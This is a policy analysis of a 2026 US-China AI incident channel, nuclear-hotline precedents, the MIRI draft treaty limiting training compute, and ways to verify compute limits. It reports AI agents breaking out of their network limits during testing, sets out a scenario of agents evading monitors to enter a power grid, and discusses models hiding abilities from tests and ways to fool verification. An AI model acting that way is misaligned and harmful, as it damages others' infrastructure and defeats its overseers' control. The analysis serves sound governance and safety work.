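As of 5 December, neither government had announced whether the channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What the two governments wrote

The American and Chinese governments published separate lists of results from the Washington summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American text, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) contains the Chinese one.

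| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
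| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such agreement |

The texts are otherwise almost identical, so the negotiators probably settled the wording together. When reporters asked about the terminology, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. American officials use "super intelligence" as another name for AI, so the difference looks harmless for now. But researchers usually use the term for a system far more capable than any human. In a dispute over an incident with an ordinary model, a government that wanted to stay silent could argue that the American text didn't cover it.

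The two governments also disagree about whether the talks should lead to global governance of AI. China's foreign ministry called them an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wants the UN to have a central role in it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned that such a dialogue must not drift towards global governance, Stan reports. A two-way channel suits both governments because they don't have to settle this disagreement to use it.

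EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements just before the Shenzhen meeting didn't define a reportable incident, name the people who would staff the channel, or explain what either side should do after an alert.

Bessent came closest to defining an incident when he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models, but this leaves some cases unclear. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American hospital, China may not know about the attack and may no longer consider the model its own. A stolen American model would create a similar problem. The governments could avoid some of these disputes by defining incidents by their effects, such as an intrusion into a power grid, and asking whichever side learns of one to report it.

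The channel's usefulness depends on which office answers. A trade official can pass on a warning but can't tell whether the country's intelligence services were behind an intrusion. The two militaries have separately promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. If AI agents entered a military network, the incident could fall under both the AI channel and the memorandum, and conflicting answers from two offices would make the other side more suspicious.

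### Detecting, alerting and responding

The channel would be one part of a larger system for dealing with emergencies.

| Stage | What it requires | What the two governments have announced |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Monitoring in AI companies and data centres, and a duty to report to the government | A planned exchange of testing practice |
| Alerting | A definition of an incident, a secure line, and people on duty at both ends | An agreement to set up a channel |
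| Responding | Agreed steps to stop the system, limit the damage and avoid retaliation | An American plan to discuss shared protocols |

Better tests could reveal dangerous behaviour before a company releases a model, but OpenAI's agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026 before release, during training and testing. In June, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. In July, about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

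The two countries would therefore gain more from comparing how they contain models during tests than from comparing the test questions. Information about containment is also less sensitive than information about tests for dangerous abilities.

Detecting AI incidents depends mostly on companies, which have no formal role in the channel. The Americans had planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, but the plan appears in neither summit text.

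### When AI agents enter the other side's infrastructure

The following scenario resembles the OpenAI incidents, except that the victim is in China. An American company is testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. Without anyone ordering it, the agents get past the limits on their network access and break into the computers of a Chinese power company.

| Time since the break-in | Event | What the Americans know | What the Chinese know |
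|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | The agents enter the power company's network | Nothing, because the AI company's monitors miss it | Nothing |
| 6 hours | The power company finds the intruders | Nothing | The traffic comes from American servers, but its purpose is unclear |
| 10 hours | The AI company notices and stops the agents it can find | The company knows, and its government doesn't | The intruders have gone quiet, so they may have left or hidden |
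| 14 hours | The AI company informs the US government, which sends an alert | Which agents were involved and roughly what they did | The United States describes the intrusion as an accident |
| 2 days | Engineers compare records | What the Chinese choose to share | Whether the American details match their own |

The dangerous period is from the sixth hour to the fourteenth, when China knows that somebody is inside its power grid but has heard nothing from the United States. China could use the channel to ask, but that would reveal that it had found the intruders, which could help a real attacker hide better. American officials would also have to reply, truthfully, that they knew nothing, and China would be unable to tell this from a false denial.

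China can learn from the alert which servers the agents used, when the company stopped them and whom to call. But the alert can't prove that nobody ordered the break-in, since a government that had ordered it would have good reason to send the same message. The company may also have missed some of the agents, and China can't know whether American intelligence will see whatever they copied.

An alert reassures China only to the extent that an attacker would be less likely to send it. Suppose American AI agents break into Chinese computers, and China initially sees a 50% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If the United States would be 80% likely to call it an accident whether or not it was one, the message leaves that chance at 50%. Now suppose the alert lists every machine the agents entered, including some that the Chinese hadn't found. An American government that had suffered an accident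 might send such a list 60% of the time, while an attacker, who would lose access to those machines, might do so only 3% of the time. The chance of a deliberate attack then falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 60), or about 5%.

An attacker could still give up a few machines and keep others, so the list isn't proof. But it is far more useful than an assurance, and the two sides could agree in advance that alerts should include such a list. They would have to accept that a detailed list also shows the other side how much a company can see of its agents' work.

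In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. He considers a hotline a step in the right direction. Because Australia is an American ally, it had less reason to suspect an attack when an OpenAI model entered its Medicare service.

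### The hotline of 1963 and the convention of 1986

Older arrangements for nuclear emergencies come in two forms. Some give governments a way to talk, and others oblige them to.

The direct line between Washington and Moscow belongs to the former group. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect their capitals by teleprinter. Each promised to keep its end working at all times and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Neither had to send anything, and each could decide for itself what counted as an emergency. Operators exchanged test messages every hour to find faults before a crisis.

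The American and Soviet governments first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. The Soviet Union could see the aircraft, and the message explained their purpose. The hotline was less useful in 1979, when President Carter protested against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter publicly called this untrue.

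In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. The country that owned the weapon had to make every effort to render it harmless.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident extended a similar duty to many states. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government publicly admitted the accident only two days later, after radiation alarms had gone off at a nuclear plant in Sweden. States adopted the convention that September. It covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state concerned must immediately tell the IAEA and the states at risk what happened, when and where, and then send further information. Every member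 must have a contact point that is always available.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Notification convention, 1986 | American–Chinese AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency, as either government sees it | A release of radioactive material that may affect another state | A "serious incident", with no published definition |
| Duty to send a message | None | Immediate notice, with time, place and nature of the accident | None announced |
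| Who receives it | Operators who pass it to the head of government | A contact point on duty at all times | Not announced |
| What follows | The leaders decide | More information, and consultations on request | Not announced |

So far the AI channel resembles the hotline, although Bessent's talk of prompt alerts suggests something closer to the convention. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) describes the channel as a way for either nation to alert the other, which is weaker than a promise to do so.

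A duty to report an accident doesn't guarantee that a state will report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state has reported an accident. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has no penalty for failing to report, and states can opt out of its procedures for binding settlement of disputes.

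An AI incident would be easier to conceal than a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak. Any country can measure radiation in its own air, and the mixture of elements helps identify the source. The victim of an AI intrusion sees traffic from rented servers, which a company's runaway agents, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could be using. A duty to report AI incidents would therefore depend more on states' honesty than the nuclear convention does.

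The closest precedent in cyberspace is also only partly encouraging. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear warning centres for messages about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message, but the two governments had no agreed way to establish the facts, and Russia kept denying involvement.

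### Who may switch systems off?

Since a warning does little good if nobody stops the system, the two countries could also agree on a way to shut down runaway AI wherever it is running. They would then have to decide who can trigger the shutdown.

If either government can trigger the shutdown mechanism alone, it can use it as a weapon. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, China could declare an AI emergency and halt the American data centres used to plan military supplies, without having to hack them. The United States could do the same to China. Both would foresee this and keep their most important systems out of the mechanism's reach. The mechanism would then cover mainly systems that neither side minded losing, and would exclude military AI, which could do some of the worst damage.

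If both governments have to agree, the shutdown may come too late or never. The government that controls the data centre would have to admit that a company on its territory had lost control, and accept the losses from the shutdown on a rival's word. It would want to investigate first. But if a runaway agent and each of its copies made one new copy an hour, there would be about 4,000 agents after 12 hours.

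Even a government that believed the warning might refuse to shut the system down, because it would pay for the shutdown while foreigners suffered most of the harm. Suppose a shutdown costs the host country $200 million, and the host thinks the warning is 90% likely to be right. If the danger is real and nobody stops the system, it will cause $100 million of damage at home and $5 billion abroad. The host's expected loss from doing nothing is $90 million, so it saves money by refusing, even though the expected loss to both countries together is about $4.6 billion. The host would have a reason to act if it had to pay for damage abroad, but no court could make the United States or China pay.

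A narrower mechanism might be less open to abuse. The governments could limit it to blocking named accounts or servers, and let any block expire after 24 hours unless both agreed to extend it. This would reduce the harm from a false alarm in peacetime. It would offer less protection at the start of a war, when an attacker might need only 24 hours.

The 1971 agreement avoided the problem by leaving each state in charge of its own weapons. A similar rule for AI would require the country where a system runs to stop it within a fixed time after a credible warning. The other country could see whether the traffic had stopped, but not whether idle copies remained. Meanwhile, the victim could disconnect its own networks without anyone's permission. This is probably the most that the United States and China could agree on soon, and it still relies on the host country to act against one of its own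 companies.

### Would either side use the channel?

Chinese and American officials have failed to reach each other in past crises, even though they had ways to do so. In 1999, American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. China was the aggrieved party both times and had little interest in hearing an explanation. It would be in the same position if American AI agents broke into its power grid.

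Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, is more hopeful. He told The Straits Times that the channel could become the first mechanism between the two countries designed for AI crises. He thinks it requires only that both countries accept they are vulnerable, not that they have strategic trust. He wants them to name contact points, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures, which would fill most of the gaps in the September texts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, also thinks the mechanism is easily achievable but questions whether the two sides will use it effectively. He expects it to have little effect on the AI race, since companies in both countries will keep seeking an advantage.

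Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI makes it easier for him to approve such talks. AFP's report in The Straits Times also quotes Chan as calling an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, so the channel may be the most the two governments can manage for now.

Sun's argument is the stronger one when neither side wants an accident to escalate, which is also when a message can do the most good. The governments could use the line regularly for minor incidents and test messages, which would make it more likely that somebody answers in a serious one. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two governments to get used to talking before they have to. Routine use would also quickly show whether the two sides mean the same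 thing by "incident".

Other countries may need their own hotlines. *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* (Wickham) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called on 5 December for crisis hotlines between the West and China, together with incident reporting and testing. An American–Chinese channel would not have helped Australia in June, because the model in its Medicare service belonged to a company in an allied country.

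## Limiting training: a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

States could agree not to create the most dangerous AI systems, rather than rely on warnings after something has gone wrong. They could do this by limiting the computation that anyone may use to train a model. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a full draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its fifteen articles would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

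Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so much better than humans at thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe that developers aren't on course to make such a system safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, so they intend the draft for use if governments change their minds.

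### What the parties would give up

Under Article I, the parties promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so Article IV limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, which is easier to measure.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
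| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned computation, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

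An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. A data centre with 10,000 of them would reach the upper limit in about 2.9 days.

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much computation produces dangerous abilities, and because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

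Other researchers have proposed very different thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would forbid training only above 10<sup>27</sup>. The highest threshold is a million times the lowest. Some of the gap reflects different aims, since a threshold for extra scrutiny can be lower than one for a ban, but it also reflects weak evidence for any particular number.

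Article V would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Large data centres could stay where they are, while small clusters would move into bigger sites and their owners would use them remotely. A broken chip would count as a working one until its owner destroyed it under supervision, which would stop owners from reporting working chips as broken and then selling them.

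The parties would have 120 days to do all this. In an appendix, however, Scher and colleagues expect states to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest only in the second year. On that timetable, even honest states would miss the 120-day deadline. Separate deadlines for each size would be easier to meet, but would also give a dishonest state more time to hide chips.

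Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Such monitoring is more realistic for AI chips than for most products because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for them.

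The United States and China would run the treaty through a two-member Executive Council, where each would have a veto. The council could later admit other members. A technical body would do the daily work, and its director could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. The two members could amend the treaty for everyone, while other parties could only make recommendations. This arrangement reflects who builds the most powerful AI and would allow quick decisions, but states such as France or India might not want to join a treaty that two other governments can rewrite.

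### Outsiders, enforcement and exit

The parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states that stayed out of the treaty. Those states could still rent computing power from monitored data centres. The parties could also punish a state that built dangerous AI outside the treaty, so joining would bring access and protection.

To detect cheating, Article X would have the parties protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. The parties could also call for inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it.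 The MIRI draft would be stronger if either country could demand an inspection of the other.

The timetable for disputes is another weak point. Under Article XI, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run before the explanation was due. Scher and colleagues call these deadlines aggressive, and they are by arms control standards, but inspectors would need the power to stop a suspicious run before discussing it.

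Article XII, the most controversial part of the treaty, lets any party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies they should come only after milder steps such as sanctions. A party taking such action must state publicly what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

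Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in self-defence anyway, and that written rules deter violators and make force easier to limit. This is reasonable for the parties, but the article also covers states that never joined, and a treaty can't take away their right to defend themselves. A nuclear-armed outsider would probably treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's agreement.

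The treaty has no end date. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Finke's proposal, with a fixed term and four months' notice, would require much less of a departing state. A government that leaves because it wants powerful AI is unlikely to destroy the means of building it, and Scher and colleagues concede that withdrawal is a hard problem. They mention stronger options, such as off-switches that each power could use on the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

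Scher and colleagues don't expect states to accept all of this at once. They sketch a path from joint declarations to secure communication channels, then advance notice of large training runs, and finally binding limits. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 roughly matches one of the early steps.

### A treaty that allows large runs after an audit

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, which would permit large training runs as long as auditors found the risk acceptable. Their proposal differs from the MIRI draft in most other respects too.

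| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Forbidden above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed above a threshold, subject to audits before and during the run |
| Who sets the threshold | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | A network of national AI safety institutes |
| Research on better algorithms | Partly banned | No limits |
| A joint international laboratory | Possible later, as one condition for lifting the limits | Allowed, but under the same rules as everyone else |
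| Who stops a violation | Any party, in the last resort by force | The state where the developer is based |

Government auditors would examine the model, including its inner workings, at intervals during development. Accredited private firms would check the developer's security and management, as they do in other high-risk industries. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses. If the auditors concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse or loss of control, the state would have to make sure work on it paused.

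This treaty would cost much less than a halt, and states could introduce parts of it, such as security audits, almost immediately. But it depends heavily on the quality of the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers also disagree about who should have to prove what. Luca Righetti wants tests so demanding that policymakers would be convinced a model was dangerous if it passed them, but many risky runs would go ahead if auditors needed proof of danger to stop them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe. They accept that this is beyond current science, so requiring it would turn the conditional treaty into a ban for now.

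National institutes may also be able to examine only their own country's models in depth, because companies and governments won't show the inner workings to foreigners. The United States would then have to accept Chinese audits of Chinese models, and China would have to accept American audits of American models. Friendly countries could probably agree to recognise each other's audits. For the two rivals, some form of joint testing seems necessary in a neutral data centre, which nobody has built yet.

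Scher and colleagues' more basic objection to waiting for test results is that a dangerous model already exists by the time it fails a test. States would then have to control its use and guard its weights as well as limit further training. Audits during a run reduce this problem if dangerous abilities appear gradually, but do little if the abilities appear late or the model hides them. The case for the conditional treaty therefore depends on tests that give warning early enough to act, which is harder to achieve when models can detect that they are being tested.

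### Checking a run before, during and after

Both treaties need a way to confirm that a declared training run is what the developer claims. The checks begin with a training plan, which contains the code, the data and the expected computation. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors read it at the developer's site and may not take copies away.

Once they approve it, they could issue a licence that unlocks the hardware. The authority would sign a digital permit for particular chips, with a maximum amount of computation and an expiry date. Each chip would check the signature, count its operations and stop when it reached the limit. Harack and colleagues list licences for specific models as a possible mechanism. A licence prevents violations rather than just revealing them, but only if the owner can't tamper with the chip.

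Monitors then have to check what the chips do during the run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely separate layers of checks:

- Security features inside the chips keep a record of their work.
- Devices on the network intercept the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared job.
- Sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
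- Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies make their own enquiries.

The first three would give the most detailed evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. The other three need little new technology and could start soon, but how well they work depends on the loyalty of the people involved.

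After the run, the developer hands over a training transcript, which lists the data in the order the model received them and includes snapshots of the model's weights at regular intervals. The developer must have committed to each snapshot during the run, so that it can't rewrite the record later. A proof of training then works as follows:

1. The verifier picks some stretches of the run at random.
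2. For each one, it loads the snapshot from the start of the stretch and repeats the training on the declared data.
3. It compares the result with the developer's next snapshot. If they differ by more than a small tolerance, the transcript is wrong.

The tolerance is necessary because chips don't always round numbers the same way. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 stretches and the developer has faked 50 of them. Repeating 60 stretches chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of hitting at least one fake, and takes 6% of the computation of the original run. The odds are worse if the developer can design fake data or code that passes the comparison, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

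A valid transcript proves that the declared run took place, but the chips might also have done undeclared work. Verifiers therefore also need to compare the total declared work with the most the site could have done. Over 30 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the sensors are accurate to within 5%, about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a month could go unnoticed, which is half the upper limit in the MIRI draft and fifty times the lower limit.

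Low thresholds are therefore hard to verify even at declared sites. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for work that takes thousands of leading chips several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times MIRI's upper limit. Unless the verification methods become far more precise, they would suit a conditional treaty with a high threshold much better than a ban that starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

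### Blunt and fine-grained hardware limits

A blunt limit restricts what chips can do, whatever job they are running. Inspectors can switch chips off, cap their speed, or connect them with slow cables. Slow cables hinder training because, with the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. A site with slow connections could still serve a chatbot to the public but would struggle to train a new one.

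An inspector can check a cable without seeing any code or data, so blunt limits expose few secrets. But they also block harmless work, such as training a large model for drug discovery. They may stop working if developers find ways to train with less communication, as Harack and colleagues assume they will. Reinforcement learning already blurs the distinction between training and ordinary use, since a model spends much of that kind of training producing answers.

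Fine-grained limits can allow some computing jobs and block others. A chip licensed for one medical model could train that model at full speed but run nothing else, and tests could run on secret data without revealing the data. Harack and colleagues favour controls on computing hardware partly because they can be this precise. But such controls need chips that neither the owner nor a foreign government can subvert. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand capable states, and existing chips would then have to be replaced or refitted.

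Governments that wanted a treaty soon would have to start with blunt limits and relax them as better tools arrived. The MIRI draft follows this order, with on-site inspectors first and tamper-resistant chips later. Unlike slow cables, precise controls also carry the danger that whoever can refuse a licence can shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such step.

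### Finding the sites nobody declared

None of these checks help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. The table shows how quickly hidden sites of different sizes could reach MIRI's upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second.

| H100s | Approximate power | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | How conspicuous the site is |
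|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | Satellites usually find it, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Its cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | Nothing distinctive |
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | Small enough to stay undeclared |

Scher and colleagues' own times are about two and a half times shorter, because they assume that developers use faster, less precise arithmetic.

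A lower threshold makes it more expensive to monitor known chips and track new ones, but this is still possible because inspectors can deal with each chip individually. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. With a lower threshold, inspectors have to pick out these sites from far more buildings. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary American businesses also use about as much electricity as a site with 100 H100s. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

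Sales records narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest too, which would leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but a million chips would be enough for 100 secret sites with 10,000 chips each. Investigators would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI had located the data centres for only 15% of the total.

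Informants may be the best hope of finding a well-hidden site, but a smaller site is also less likely to have one. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is only 18%, and a government would choose those 20 for their loyalty. Koopmanschap and Barten also reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones.

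How much this matters depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous system. A secret run slightly above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would threaten nobody today, since companies have released many larger models. If a dangerous system takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to train it, giving the other side time to find the site, and a site with 1,000 would need eight years. A treaty could therefore miss many small sites now and still achieve its purpose, but it would lose this margin as algorithms improved.

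### Should a treaty ban research?

Scher and colleagues want to preserve the margin by restricting research. Article VIII covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify such research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or banned. The parties would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

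Scher and colleagues call bans on research normally a bad idea but defend this one as unavoidable. If the computation needed to train a given system keeps falling at its historical rate of about two-thirds a year, a system that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> after five years, and 100 H100s in an ordinary-looking building could train it in four months. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider worse than restricting a narrow field of research. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven. A completely different approach to AI might need very few chips.

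Critics can reply that such a ban would be even harder to check than a limit on chips, since a few people with ordinary computers can make an important discovery. Article IX relies on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were essential, so governments could keep track of many of them. AI systems have since taken over a growing share of the laboratories' research. A list of human experts is less useful when a state can put thousands of AI agents on the same problem, and a treaty would now have to monitor what existing models are working on.

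The ban would also be hard to define, because many safety methods make models more useful. If officials defined it too broadly, they could stop the safety work that the halt is meant to allow time for. Restrictions on publishing and teaching would face legal challenges in democracies. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government dropped its best-known case under the law, against a magazine that wanted to print the principle of the hydrogen bomb.

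Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But they gave up only a few experiments, while the MIRI draft would close most of a profitable field.

The argument for a research ban is strong if the halt must last for decades, because any fixed limit on computation would become useless in that time, but much weaker if the halt is short. After two years of progress at the historical rate, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would still need almost 11 months to train the system in the example. A two-year treaty could probably rely on a falling threshold and a promise not to publish the most important advances, although a sudden jump in efficiency could still make it ineffective.

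### The dispute over slowing down

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that nobody could verify an agreement to slow AI development. The Chinese government has also rejected a slowdown. Baker and colleagues describe how the United States and China's fear of each other has weakened AI rules in both countries. In the United States, technology lobbyists argued that strict safety laws would give China the lead. China backed away from stricter proposals amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to its security.

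Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a different position in 2026 essays on pacing frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company can do this without a treaty or inspectors, but it can't wait long unless its competitors wait too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even if every US company paused, the nearest Chinese competitor would catch up in around six months.

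Verification researchers only partly agree with Sacks. Harack and colleagues agree with him about the tools available in 2025, but not about what five years of serious effort could produce. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, though they have not built or tested most of these solutions. Scher and colleagues would not wait for better technology, since inspectors can already confirm that a chip has no power. Koopmanschap and Barten are closer to Sacks's view, because they doubt that states could find every hidden site.

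Sacks is therefore right about a low limit that states would have to enforce everywhere, at least with current tools. The claim is much less convincing for very large runs at declared data centres, where inspectors know which chips to watch. Governments can also find out whether the methods work there before they negotiate any limits. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes in which experts try to cheat the system. The United States and China could each start by opening one commercial data centre to such a trial, using a training run that contains no secrets.

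## Regulating fine-tuning and deployment in data centres: the problem of freely copied models

A limit on training does not affect existing models. Anyone who has a model's weights can keep running and fine-tuning it. States could agree on rules for both activities, but they would struggle to apply them to open-weight models because nobody knows where all the copies are.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the difficulty. Moonshot began offering it over the internet on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in early November. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model has about 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It scores 65.7% on a test of programming tasks, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but large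 companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement.

Copies of such a model spread immediately. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 27 July. That same day, one online marketplace was offering the model from seven providers (Willison, 2026). At half a byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive.

### Checking the hardware or protecting the model

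Harack and colleagues separate two aims a treaty could have. The first is to make sure that whenever people use particular hardware to change or run a model, they follow the rules. The second is to make sure that no copy of a particular model, wherever it is, is ever changed against the rules.

States could still pursue the hardware aim for K3.1 Pro. Inspectors could check fine-tuning in a monitored data centre in the same way as a training run. But they would learn nothing about copies elsewhere, and small sites matter more here than for training. About 18 H100s could hold K3.1 Pro in memory at half a byte per parameter, only slightly more than the 16 that the MIRI draft treaty would leave undeclared. Newer chips have more memory, so an owner would need fewer.

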